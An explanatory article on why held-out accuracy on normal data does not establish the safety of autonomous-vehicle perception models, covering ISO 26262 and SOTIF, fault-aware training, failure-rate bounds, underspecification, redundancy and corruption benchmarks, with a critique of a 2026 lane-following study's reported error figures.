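# Does validation on normal data show that an autonomous vehicle's perception model is safe? The argument, fault-aware training and targeted augmentation

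## Perception models, normal data and the claim in dispute

Many times a second, an autonomous vehicle's sensors record its surroundings, perception software works out what is there, and other software decides how to steer and brake. A perception model, nearly always a neural network, turns sensor data into something the rest of the vehicle can act on: objects with positions and speeds, lanes, free space or, in "end-to-end" systems, steering commands. It learns from recorded examples rather than hand-written rules, so engineers have to test it to find out how good it is.

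Most vehicles carry some mix of cameras, LiDAR and radar. Cameras offer high resolution and help identify objects, but they depend on light, and depth has to be estimated geometrically from their images. LiDAR, which usually times the return of laser pulses, measures three-dimensional shape. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and relative speed, and copes best with darkness and bad weather. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) note in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that fog scatters LiDAR pulses and that highly reflective surroundings can produce false "ghost" targets in radar data.

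In *LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems*, for example, Pasandideh and Rettberg (2026) trained a small camera model to keep a small wheeled robot in its lane on a physical track. The model takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs two numbers, x and y, which mark the lane centre in that image. A controller can then steer towards that point. The model is a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image-recognition network, adapted to output coordinates instead of a category.

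### How engineers score such a model

Developers normally divide their recordings into a training set, a validation set and a test set. They fit the model's parameters to the training set and use the model's score on the validation set to decide when to stop training and which version to keep. They use the test set only at the end, to evaluate the chosen version. Held-out accuracy is the model's score on examples that resemble the training data but were not used in training, usually reported as one average over all of them.

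Pasandideh and Rettberg trained their model for 150 passes over the training images and reached an R² of about 0.85 on the validation images. R² is one minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the average lane position, so the model's squared error was about 15% of that baseline. The average distance between predicted and true lane centre was 0.125 in normalised image coordinates. The training loss fell below 0.001, while the validation loss settled near 0.011, more than ten times higher, even though all the images were free of faults.

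How the developers split the data also matters. If they shuffle the frames of a video at random, a test frame may be only a fraction of a second away from a training frame. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a dataset of driving clips with artificially degraded images, has a stricter split, with five whole scenarios for development and five others for testing. All three night scenarios are in the test half, and the motorway and car park scenarios are in the development half. A high score is harder to achieve on that test half than on shuffled frames, and it measures how well the model handles scenarios that weren't used in development.

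"Validation" has two meanings in this field, which causes confusion. To a machine-learning engineer, it means a model's score on a set of examples. ISO (2022), the safety standard discussed below, defines it as assurance, based on examination and tests, that a system will meet its acceptance criteria with enough confidence. One such criterion might be a maximum number of incidents per hour. A model can therefore pass validation in the machine-learning sense before anyone has begun the validation defined in the standard.

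### Normal data, degradation and fault

Normal data, also called nominal data, comes from working sensors in conditions that the training set represents well. Snow, for example, is normal for a model trained on recordings of Norwegian winters but not for one trained only on recordings from Arizona. Degradation is a loss of input quality from any cause. A corruption is a synthetic transformation that imitates a degradation, such as a filter that adds fog to a clear photograph. Corruptions usually come in several levels of severity.

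In automotive safety, a "fault" is an abnormal condition that can cause a component or system to fail. A fault may appear as an error, which is a discrepancy between a measured or computed value and the correct one. The error may then lead to a failure, in which the component stops behaving as its designers intended. Perception researchers commonly use "fault" more loosely, for anything that corrupts sensor output, including fog and glare. Possenti and colleagues explicitly adopt this looser usage.

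The strict sense matters because it determines which of two international standards covers a hazard. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), better known as ISO 26262, deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. One example is a dead pixel, an element of the image sensor that stops responding and leaves a fixed dark or bright dot. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, deals with systems that work as built but are not good enough for their conditions, for example when sun glare makes the image useless even though every part of the camera works.

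Whether a problem is a fault in the strict sense depends on its origin, not its severity. One dead pixel among some 50,000 is a fault, though it may not change the lane estimate. Low sun may hide the lane markings completely without being a fault.

ISO wrote the newer standard to fill a gap in the older one. The scope of the first edition of ISO 26262 explicitly excluded how well a system performs when nothing is broken (ISO, 2011). ISO explains in the 2022 document that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and covers dangerous departures from it. But a system that relies on sensing its surroundings can be hazardous without any such departure, for instance because an algorithm tolerates too little variation in its sensor input. ISO adds that this applies particularly to machine learning.

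ISO 21448 also describes how such a weakness leads to harm. For the lane model, low sun is the triggering condition. It activates a performance insufficiency, here the model's inability to find lane markings in a washed-out image. The model then outputs a wrong lane centre. If no other component catches the mistake, the vehicle drifts, which is hazardous behaviour. Whether anyone is hurt depends on who is in the next lane and whether somebody regains control in time.

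Some cases do not fall clearly under one standard or the other. Possenti and colleagues cite a cracked lens that lets in moisture, where a hardware fault and the weather act together. They add that a sensor slowly losing its calibration with age may fall under either standard. ISO's own overview table lists weather under both.

### Accurate, robust, safe

The disputed inference is that a model is safe to use because it scores well on held-out normal data. Few engineers would defend it in those words, but a decision to deploy relies on it when a good score is the main evidence. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) observed in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* that the validation of learned models often relies on simple accuracy over large test sets. The inference conflates three separate claims.

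"Accurate" here means that the model's average error is low on examples like those in its training set. The R² of 0.85 is the right kind of evidence for this claim.

A perception model is robust if its error stays low when its input degrades. A claim of robustness is incomplete unless it names the types of degradation and their severity, because a model may perform well in rain and badly in glare. It also matters whether "robust" means a small drop in performance or a low error after the drop, since a model that is already inaccurate can get only slightly worse in fog.

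Whether the vehicle is safe depends on more than its perception model. ISO defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk is unreasonable if society would judge it unacceptable in the context. Hazards arise from the behaviour of the whole vehicle, so safety depends on its speed, brakes, other sensors and operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the makers specify the system). A mediocre lane model may be safe enough in a shuttle that moves at walking pace and stops when its detections are uncertain. At 130 km/h, even an excellent model may be unsafe if its rare errors come in bursts.

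Mohseni and colleagues at Texas A&M University and NVIDIA use error rates to draw a similar distinction between accuracy and robustness. They distinguish the gap between a model's training and test errors from its "operational error", the error rate in the open world, which can exceed the test-set rate. A test set measures the gap directly, but it measures operational error only to the extent that the road resembles the test set.

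Robustness doesn't guarantee safety either. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) compares driving models under artificial sensor corruption, measuring both the distance between the planned and recorded paths and the collision rate. Two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, had low path error under corruption but still did badly on the collision measures. Half a metre of deviation adds the same path error whether it leads towards an empty verge or a parked van.

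### Two remedies, one formula

If normal data does not prepare a model for degraded input, the obvious response is to train it on degraded input. Researchers do this under two names, fault-aware training and targeted augmentation, and one formula covers the core of both:

$$\min_{w}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\;\big[\,\ell\big(h_w(f(x)),\,y\big)\,\big]$$

Here x is a sensor input and y is its correct answer, with the pair drawn from D, the distribution of normal examples. The function f is a transformation, such as "add light fog" or "blacken the lower half", drawn at random from a distribution Q. The model h, with parameters w, receives only the transformed input f(x). The loss ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from y. Training searches for the parameters that minimize the average loss over both examples and transformations. Ordinary training is the special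 case in which every transformation drawn from Q leaves the input unchanged.

A computer cannot average over every possible fog, so Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The geometry of invariant learning*, give a practical version that applies n sampled transformations to each of m training examples and averages the loss over all m × n results. The earlier *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (2022) has the same construction and links it to work from 2000 on "vicinal" risk, in which each training example stands for a small neighbourhood of similar ones instead of a single point.

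In fault-aware training, Q comes from a fault model, which describes which sensor or hardware faults can occur, how often and how severely. The developers may also change the architecture, for example so that the network can ignore a camera that has gone dark and rely on LiDAR. The formula does not capture such changes, which alter h itself. In targeted augmentation, Q comes from the conditions where the vehicle will drive. For a delivery route along a foggy coast, Q would contain a lot of fog and hardly any sand.

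The two methods overlap. Adding fog to a clear image of the lane is fault injection under the loose sense of "fault", and for the coastal route it is also augmentation for expected weather. The pixels and their effect on the parameters are the same either way. The methods differ in where Q came from, which matters for cases such as a frozen video frame, which can't be predicted from a weather forecast, or an unfamiliar style of road marking, which isn't on any list of sensor faults.

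A bad choice of Q harms the model. The formula keeps y fixed while x changes, which is right only if the transformation leaves the correct answer unchanged. Bouyahia and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where enough rotation turns a 6 into a 9. In an illustration from *Learning Augmentation Distributions using Transformed Risk Minimization* (2021), rotations of up to 180° hurt a model for which 45° was the appropriate range. For the lane model, light fog doesn't change the correct answer, but knocking the camera sideways does, because the lane centre then appears elsewhere in the image and the label has to move with it. If fog is so dense that no marking is visible, the label is still correct, but nothing in the image reveals it. The model then keeps its loss down by learning to output something near the average lane position, a guess that looks no different from a measurement.

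Bouyahia and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gap between a model's training loss and its expected loss on the original data. One term in that limit grows as the transformed data moves away from the original, so mild transformations tend to help and aggressive ones to hurt when the model is judged on normal data. The term vanishes when the model is judged on the transformed data instead. For a car that has to drive in fog, a slightly worse score on clear images may therefore be acceptable in exchange for better performance in fog, but testing on clear images alone would show only the decline. The theory supports this only by analogy. The proofs concern transformations that can be undone, such as rotations, though they can be extended to others, and the experiments used small rotations and shifts of pictures of digits and clothing.

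Both remedies make the resulting model harder to test. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) points out that a developer who knows the test corruptions can trivially adapt to them by adding them to the training set. If the same fog filter produces the training and test images, fog has become part of normal data, and a high score again measures only held-out accuracy. Researchers therefore keep some corruptions out of training and test on those. A held-out corruption may be a more severe setting of a familiar filter, a different program for making fog, or another kind of degradation such as glare, and these tests vary widely in difficulty. The 2021 paper introduced a new set of corruptions for this purpose. Some augmentation methods still beat a model trained without them on this set, though they differed in how well their gains carried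 over.

ISO 21448 lists restricting the function and handing over control among its measures, so retraining is not the only option. For example, a vehicle that does not drive in fog needs no fog training, provided it can recognise fog. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that the only known approach is to train on large amounts of data representing every possible road condition.

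### The argument from 2020 to 2026

A 2020 review by Mohseni and colleagues already called test-set accuracy "definitely insufficient" for safety-critical use, because real-world examples may differ from the test set. They based this claim on that reasoning rather than on an experiment. They thought inherently safe AI was far off and instead recommended monitors that detect likely errors while the vehicle is driving, and training methods, such as data augmentation, that make the model more robust.

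In April 2026, Pasandideh and Rettberg restated the objection after testing their lane model on artificially degraded images. They concluded that performance on normal data alone is insufficient for safe deployment, and called for fault-aware training and domain-specific augmentation. Their measurements of how much performance the model lost bear on the conclusion about normal data. They did not retrain the model, so evidence for either remedy has to come from other experiments.

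## What a score on held-out normal data can prove

Engineers have to turn a held-out score into a failure rate before they can use it as evidence of safety. For the lane model, they might count a failure whenever the predicted lane centre is so far off that the controller would steer out of the lane. The average error doesn't determine how often that happens. The model's average of 0.125 could come from errors of 0.5 on a quarter of the validation images and zero on the rest, or from an error of 0.125 on every image.

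### Trials without a failure

Suppose the engineers count failures and find none in n test images. Let p be the model's true failure rate, the chance that it fails on a random image of this kind. If the images are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is small when p is large. Engineers who want 95% confidence can therefore rule out every value of p that would have given such a clean run less than a 5% chance. The values that remain satisfy

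$$(1-p)^n \ge 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \le 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 images without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, at least 95% of such tests would produce at least one failure.

The bound is inversely proportional to the size of the test set. To support a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the engineers need to test about 300,000 images without a failure. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Requiring 99.99% confidence raises the bound for a test with no failures to 9.2/n.

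Choosing between versions of a model also weakens the bound. If a team tries 20 versions on the same validation set and keeps one with a clean record, that record may be due to luck. A standard correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the 20 versions, which doubles the bound to about 6/n. Developers can avoid this larger bound by testing only the final version, once, on a separate test set.

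### Why 10,000 frames are not 10,000 trials

A camera that records 20 frames a second collects 10,000 frames in just over eight minutes. Consecutive frames look almost the same, so a model that misses a pedestrian in one will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. Suppose the 10,000 frames come from 100 scenes, and the model gets all the frames in a scene right or all of them wrong. The test then contains only 100 independent trials, and the bound is about 3% instead of 0.03%.

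How far apart two frames must be to count separately is partly guesswork. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help …*, assume that the correlation between frames is high when the car has moved less than a metre and mostly gone after ten metres. That may be reasonable for the scenery, but a smear on the lens or a bank of fog can last for kilometres, so failures due to degradation may stay correlated over much longer distances.

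*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) shows how to bound the collision rate without assuming that misses in different frames are independent. In its example, a car drives along a straight road and has to brake for stationary objects. As the car approaches an object, its perception system has several chances to detect it, one per frame. If the probability of a miss were 1 in 1,000 in each frame and the misses were independent, the system would miss the object in all of three frames only once in a billion approaches. The paper instead assumes the worst case, in which a system that misses the object in the most favourable frame also misses it in all the others. Even then, the chance of a collision is at most 1 in 1,000 per approach. If the car meets fewer than one object per 100 km, it will average fewer than one collision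 per 100,000 km.

By the 3/n bound, a developer would need about 3,000 independent approaches without a miss to support that figure of 1 in 1,000. Collecting them on the road would take about 300,000 km of driving, as much as testing the collision rate directly. Staging the approaches on a track is quicker, but the result applies to the road only if the objects, light and weather match those found there.

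### Splitting the risk by conditions

A larger test set cannot remove this last restriction. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, note that a small test error certifies performance only on new samples from exactly the same distribution. In the derivation above, p is the failure rate on images like those in the test. If those images all show clear weather through a clean lens, p is the failure rate under those conditions only.

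The gap between that rate and the overall one is easy to write down. Let q be the share of driving that takes place in degraded conditions, r_n the failure rate in normal conditions and r_d the failure rate in degraded ones. The total failure rate is

$$R = (1-q)\,r_n + q\,r_d$$

Suppose a vehicle does 2% of its driving in degraded conditions. Its perception model fails in 1 of 100,000 normal trials and 1 of 1,000 degraded trials, where a trial might be one approach to a junction. Per million trials, normal driving then contributes 9.8 failures and degraded driving 20, so 2% of the driving accounts for about two thirds of the failures. Eliminating every failure in normal conditions would reduce the total only from 29.8 to 20 per million. Halving the failure rate in degraded conditions would have nearly the same effect.

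A developer with only normal data has no estimate of r_d, and the one thing certain about it is that it cannot exceed 1. The guaranteed bound is therefore

$$R \le r_n + q$$

In the example, this comes to just over 2%, about 670 times the true rate. More normal data would lower the estimate of r_n but would not change q. To prove a total rate of 3 in 100,000 this way, the developer would have to show that degraded conditions take up less than about 11 seconds in every 100 hours of driving.

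A developer can close the gap by restricting where and when the vehicle drives, which makes q very small. This works better for weather than for faults, since an operator can cancel a trip when fog is forecast but not when a sensor is about to fail. The developer also has to measure q, which requires records of real driving.

A developer can also bound r_d separately. If q is 2%, keeping the contribution from degraded driving to at most 1 failure per 100,000 trials means showing that r_d is below 1 in 2,000. That takes about 6,000 independent degraded trials without a failure. Random driving would take about 300,000 trials to produce that many, so it is more efficient to seek out bad conditions. But r_d is itself an average over fog, glare, dirt and dead sensors. If the test contains mostly light fog and degraded driving on the road involves mostly low sun, the bound on r_d does not apply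 to the road, for the same reason that the bound on r_n did not apply to degraded driving.

If the vehicle can detect degraded conditions and leave them before the model fails, only the degraded driving that it misses or leaves too late counts towards q. A good score on normal data is no evidence that it can do this. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), image classifiers with nearly equal accuracy differed widely in how well they told unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

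### Models with the same score

The argument so far shows only that normal data do not determine r_d. In practice, all models with a given score might still behave alike in fog. Researchers at Google tested a version of this idea by training the same model many times.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but differ in other ways. A lane model could locate the lane by its painted lines or by the contrast between dark track and pale floor. If both cues are always present in the training and validation images, a model using either one scores well, and chance details of training determine which one it uses. The difference appears only when glare hides the lines or the robot moves to a room with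 a dark floor.

The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a larger relative of the lane model's network, to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters and other random choices in training. They also used 30 copies of BiT, a much larger network that had already learned from about 300 million images. These copies shared that earlier training and differed only in the random choices of the final stage. The researchers tested all the models on the standard test images and on ImageNet-C, which contains the same images with synthetic corruptions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent at the highest severity of corruption, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

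| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |

The ResNet-50 copies had nearly the same accuracy on standard images. On pixelated images the spread in accuracy was 24 times as large, and two copies could plausibly score 15% and 24%. Standard accuracy did not help to pick the better copy, because it correlated only weakly with accuracy on each type of corruption, and every 95% confidence interval for the correlation included zero.

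All the copies share most of the accuracy loss in the table. Pixelation lowered the ResNet-50s' average accuracy by about 56 percentage points, and changing the seed moved the result by only a few points either way. Underspecification adds uncertainty about the size of that loss. This uncertainty matters most to a vehicle maker at the next software update, because a retrained model with the same score on normal data may behave differently in fog. A fog test of the old version is therefore weak evidence about the new one.

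A medical case in the same paper is closer to a change of sensor. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the random start of the last stage. Accuracy varied more between copies on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The test used only 287 images from the new camera, but the difference in spread was larger than chance would readily explain. For two of the copies, the researchers also compared the predicted probability of disease with its actual frequency. The two copies' results were nearly identical on four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one.

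Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, formally define underspecification. They consider all the models that an architecture can represent and look for the largest group whose members have low training and validation error but make different predictions on shifted data, meaning data from a different distribution. The degree of underspecification is this group's share of all the models. If the group is large, validation error cannot show which member will do well on shifted data. Teney et al. conclude that performance on normal data cannot be used to choose a model for shifted data without additional assumptions.

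### When accuracy on normal data does predict robustness

Miller and colleagues found that such an assumption often holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical classifiers to modern neural networks, and ran over 100,000 evaluations. For each pair of normal and shifted test sets, they plotted every model's accuracy on the normal set against its accuracy on the shifted set. In many plots, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line.

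The fit was close even for some degraded images. Using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the researchers compared models' accuracy on clear images with their accuracy on the same images with synthetic fog. The straight line accounted for 99% of the variation among 790 models (R² = 0.990). The figure was 94% for altered brightness and 98% for satellite images from later years, a real shift rather than a simulated one. Changing the architecture, the amount of training data or the length of training generally moved a model along the line. If that held for road scenes, a developer who improved a model's score in clear weather could expect its score in fog to improve too.

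This is consistent with the Google experiment. Miller and colleagues tested models that ranged from poor to excellent, and across such a range the model that does better on normal data usually does better on shifted data too. The copies of ResNet-50 scored within a fraction of a percentage point of each other on normal data. For scores that close, the line predicts almost no difference on shifted data, so the differences that remain are scatter around the line.

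Miller and colleagues also report exceptions. When they added plain random noise to the CIFAR-10 images, R² fell to 0.44. It rose back to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs, which suggests that the kind of noise matters as well as the amount. On tissue images, models that were 95% accurate for hospitals in their training data scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% for a new hospital. This variation persisted when the researchers averaged each model's results over ten training runs.

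Even a perfect correlation would not bound the failure rate of an individual model, and their own theory helps to explain why. It describes two categories of image as overlapping clouds of points and considers a shift that changes the distance between the clouds and their width. For simple classifiers, accuracy before and after the shift then follows approximately

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx s\cdot\Phi^{-1}(\text{normal accuracy})$$

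Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where small differences in accuracy mean large relative differences in error. The slope s is the factor by which the distance between the clouds changes, divided by the factor by which their width changes.

With a slope of s = 0.7, the value in one of their simulations, a model that is 95% accurate on normal data is about 87.5% accurate after the shift. A model that fails once in 100,000 normal trials fails about once in 700 shifted ones. The second model is still the better one, but its failure rate has risen about 140-fold. A developer can find the slope only by testing on shifted data, and has to extrapolate it from models with error rates of several per cent to one that almost never fails. A small error in the slope causes a large error in the predicted failure rate. If the slope were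 0.6 instead of 0.7, the second model would fail about once in 190 shifted trials.

Tests of object detectors also show that a score on normal data can help rank models without bounding how badly they fail. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compares 61 detectors by mean average precision (mAP), a score that both missed objects and false detections lower. Detectors that scored higher on normal images also tended to score higher on whichever corruption hurt them most. But some forms of motion blur and fog made even the best-ranked detectors fail almost completely. The evidence is less clear for 76 segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a category such as road or pedestrian, because the paper's main text describes "some correlation" and its summary table a strong one.

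### When the correlation breaks down

Work from 2025 suggests that the straight lines are partly due to the choice of test data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes a model that learns to recognise cows by the pasture around them. This shortcut, called a spurious correlation, improves accuracy on similar photographs but reduces it when the background changes. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) worked out the conditions under which a shifted test set exposes such shortcuts. When those conditions hold, the straight line disappears. Most of the leading test sets they examined still showed the line, which they take as a sign that those sets do not adequately test for shortcuts.

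Averaging can also hide the problem. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard shifted test sets for groups of images in which models with higher normal accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. They found such groups, some making up more than half of the test set. Because they searched for these groups deliberately, the result shows that they exist and can be large, but not how often a vehicle would meet similar images. Even so, a safety argument can't assume that a model with a better average performs better everywhere.

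The same thing can happen in object detection. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes an experiment in which a detector could use colour as a shortcut to tell buses from trucks. When the researchers raised the strength of the colour bias from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy for trucks rose by 4.2% while truck mAP on an unbiased test set fell by 21%. A developer who saw only the biased test data would have chosen the worse detector. The researchers introduced the bias deliberately, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how strong the effect is in ordinary driving data.

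Developers can check for some of these failures without labelling any degraded images. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes running pairs of models on the shifted data and counting how often they agree. If agreement on normal and shifted data follows a straight line, accuracy usually does too, and the developer can use the line to estimate accuracy after the shift. Where the pattern held, the estimated error rate was off by no more than 2 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to detect a collapse in accuracy in fog, but far too coarse to establish an r_d of 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%.

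### How far a vehicle would have to drive

A developer could measure R directly, instead of estimating r_n and r_d separately, by driving in all the conditions the vehicle will meet. The 3/n bound applies here too, with kilometres as the trials, and Gottschalk and colleagues used it to estimate the distance required in Germany. The country had 3,046 road deaths in 2019, which is 4.0 per billion kilometres, or one per 250 million. To show with 95% confidence that an automated vehicle is no worse, a developer would need to drive about 750 million kilometres without a fatal accident.

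The researchers consider that standard too low. In their most favourable case, the vehicle has to be ten times as safe as a human driver and perception may account for half of the remaining risk. The tolerable rate is then one fatal perception failure per 5 billion kilometres, and the test distance rises to 15 billion kilometres. With one labelled frame every ten metres, the test set would contain 1.5 trillion frames. Labelling them at five minutes each on the German minimum wage would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of the country's economic output in 2019. Less favourable assumptions multiply the number of frames by about 15,000.

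These figures depend on factors that the authors acknowledge choosing without detailed justification. Testing for injuries instead of deaths would cut the data needed by a factor of roughly a hundred. A fleet can also count crashes without labelling any frames. But this exposes the public to the risk before anyone has measured it, and Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that changing most parts of the system means starting the count again.

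Redundancy could reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose a vehicle has two perception systems, and a dangerous failure occurs only when both fail at once. If each fails with probability p_s and their failures are independent, both fail with probability p_s². Each system then only has to meet the square root of the target, about one failure per 70,000 kilometres instead of one per 5 billion. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this would reduce the number of frames needed from 1.5 trillion to 52 million, or about 520,000 kilometres.

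The saving depends almost entirely on independence. If ρ is the correlation between the two systems' failures (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always fail together), the joint failure probability is approximately

$$p_{\text{joint}} \approx \rho\,p_s + p_s^2$$

When p_s is very small, the first term dominates even if the correlation is slight. With ρ = 0.01, redundancy reduces the required data by a factor of about 100 at best, compared with nearly 29,000 under independence.

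In experiments with small image classifiers, the researchers measured correlations far above 0.01. Pairs of networks that read handwritten letters had a correlation of 0.71 when they learned from the same images and 0.58 when they learned from separate sets. Giving them different architectures made almost no difference. To imitate different sensors, the researchers showed five networks the same three-dimensional digit from different angles, which lowered the average correlation to about 0.25. Extra training to make the failures less alike lowered it further, to 0.15, but made several of the networks much less accurate. Based on the lowest correlations they observed, the researchers expect redundancy to reduce the required data by at most a factor of ten.

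Digits seen from several angles are a poor substitute for a camera, a LiDAR and a radar, which differ physically and so may fail in less similar ways. A developer would still have to demonstrate that the correlation between their failures is low enough, and Gottschalk and colleagues show that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

Weather makes independence harder to achieve, because fog can degrade a camera and a LiDAR at the same time. Suppose two systems each have the failure rates of the earlier example, and their failures are independent within normal conditions and within degraded ones. Both systems then fail together in about 2 in 100 million trials, nearly all of them in the degraded 2%. Multiplying the two overall failure rates gives a figure 23 times too low. A developer who tested both systems only on normal data and multiplied the results would get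 1 in 10 billion, which is 200 times too low.

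## Tests of trained models on degraded recordings

The least expensive way to estimate how a model performs in degraded conditions is to corrupt existing recordings. Researchers take a model trained on normal data and test it on recorded images or LiDAR point clouds, then on corrupted copies of them. If the corruption leaves every object where it was, the original labels still apply. Most benchmarks apply each corruption at three or five levels of severity. Both tests use the same scenes, so the corruption accounts for any change in the score.

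### Measuring the loss

Many of these benchmarks use nuScenes, a collection of street scenes recorded with six cameras and a 32-beam LiDAR. Its main scores are mAP and the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading, speed and attributes.

Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiCorrupt*, a benchmark for detectors that combine cameras and LiDAR, calculate the share of the clean score that a model retains. If M is the score, c the corruption and s one of three severities, the share is

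$$\text{share retained}_c=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{s=1}^{3}\frac{M_{c,s}}{M_{\text{clean}}}$$

Another measure, corruption error, compares the model with a baseline model on the same corrupted data. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, base it on NDS:

$$\text{corruption error}_c=\frac{\sum_{s}(1-\text{NDS}_{c,s})}{\sum_{s}(1-\text{NDS}^{\text{baseline}}_{c,s})}$$

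Their baseline is a camera-only detector called DETR3D, which scores 100% by definition. Lower values are better.

The two measures can rank models differently. *Progressive Bird's-Eye-View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compiles results in which the camera-only detector BEVFormer has a corruption error of 99.5% under motion blur, marginally better than DETR3D. Yet BEVFormer retains only 52% of its clean score, while DETR3D retains 63%, because BEVFormer starts from a higher score and falls further.

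The measured drop in performance also depends on the score used. With noise added to the images, DETR3D retains 47% of its mAP (which falls from 34.7 to 16.3) but 67% of its NDS (from 42.2 to 28.1). Half of NDS depends on how accurately the model describes the objects it did find, so it is less sensitive to missed objects.

None of these numbers measures the degraded failure rate r_d from the previous section. A benchmark average usually gives every corruption equal weight, but r_d depends on how often each one occurs on the road. Severity also depends partly on the researchers' choices. Xie and colleagues set their levels so that the corruptions would not destroy performance entirely, which helps in comparing models but limits how large the measured losses can be.

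### The lane-following study of April 2026

Pasandideh and Rettberg used generative AI to produce the degraded images for their lane model, whereas most benchmarks use fixed filters. They started from a total of 796 images that the small robot had recorded for lane following and obstacle detection. A language model, GPT-OSS, wrote about 10,000 descriptions of camera faults and bad conditions, such as rain collecting on the lens. An image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, then redrew recorded frames to match the descriptions. The language model's output also determined how far each new image could depart from the original. Another model, CLIP, scored how well each image matched its description, and the researchers discarded poor matches.

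The resulting dataset contains 350,751 images. The researchers tested the lane model on 460 fault scenarios and published detailed results for low light, rain and fog. The table compares normal data with the mildest and worst fog scenarios. RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, and the last two rows give the share of predictions within a set distance of the true lane centre.

| Measure | Normal data | Mildest fog | Worst fog |
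|---|---|---|---|
| R² | about 0.85 | 0.835 | 0.755 |
| RMSE | 0.105 | 0.181 | 0.209 |
| Within 0.10 | not reported | 44.5% | 31.0% |
| Within 0.20 | not reported | 75.2% | 66.2% |

Rain and low light produced errors almost as large, with RMSEs of up to 0.206 and 0.204. In nine sample images with fog, the error ranged from 2 to 52 pixels in a frame 224 pixels wide and was largest where fog hid nearly all the lane markings. The scenario names are a poor guide to severity, since the worst fog scenario is labeled "FOG_SLIGHT_015".

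The paper's headline result is that RMSE rose by up to 99%, from 0.105 to 0.209. A simple check, which is not in the paper but uses only its published figures, casts doubt on that number. Because R² compares the squared error with the variance of the true lane positions, R² and RMSE together determine that variance:

$$\text{variance}=\frac{\text{RMSE}^2}{1-R^2}$$

This gives 0.011 / 0.15, or about 0.073, for normal data and 0.0437 / 0.245, or about 0.178, for the worst fog. Fog does not move the lane, so the variance should be about the same in both tests if they use similar frames. The fog value is more than twice as large, which suggests that the two RMSEs are not on the same scale.

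If the variance was equal, the fall in R² from 0.85 to 0.755 corresponds to a rise in RMSE of about 28%. The mismatch is clearer in the mildest fog scenario, where R² is only 0.015 below its normal value. That would mean a rise in RMSE of about 5%, but the reported RMSE is 72% higher.

One possible explanation is that the fault figure adds the errors in x and y, while the normal figure averages them. The normal RMSE of 0.105 must describe single coordinates, because the distance errors averaged 0.125 and a root mean square can't be smaller than the average of the same errors. If 0.209 describes distances, the matching figure per coordinate is 0.148, a rise of about 41%. The paper doesn't show which explanation is right, but a rise of 28% to 41% fits its figures better than a doubling.

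The fall in fine accuracy is also hard to measure, because the paper doesn't give the exact share of predictions on normal data that were within 0.10. It says only that "the majority" had errors below that threshold. If both tests measured error in the same way, the share fell from above 50% to 31%.

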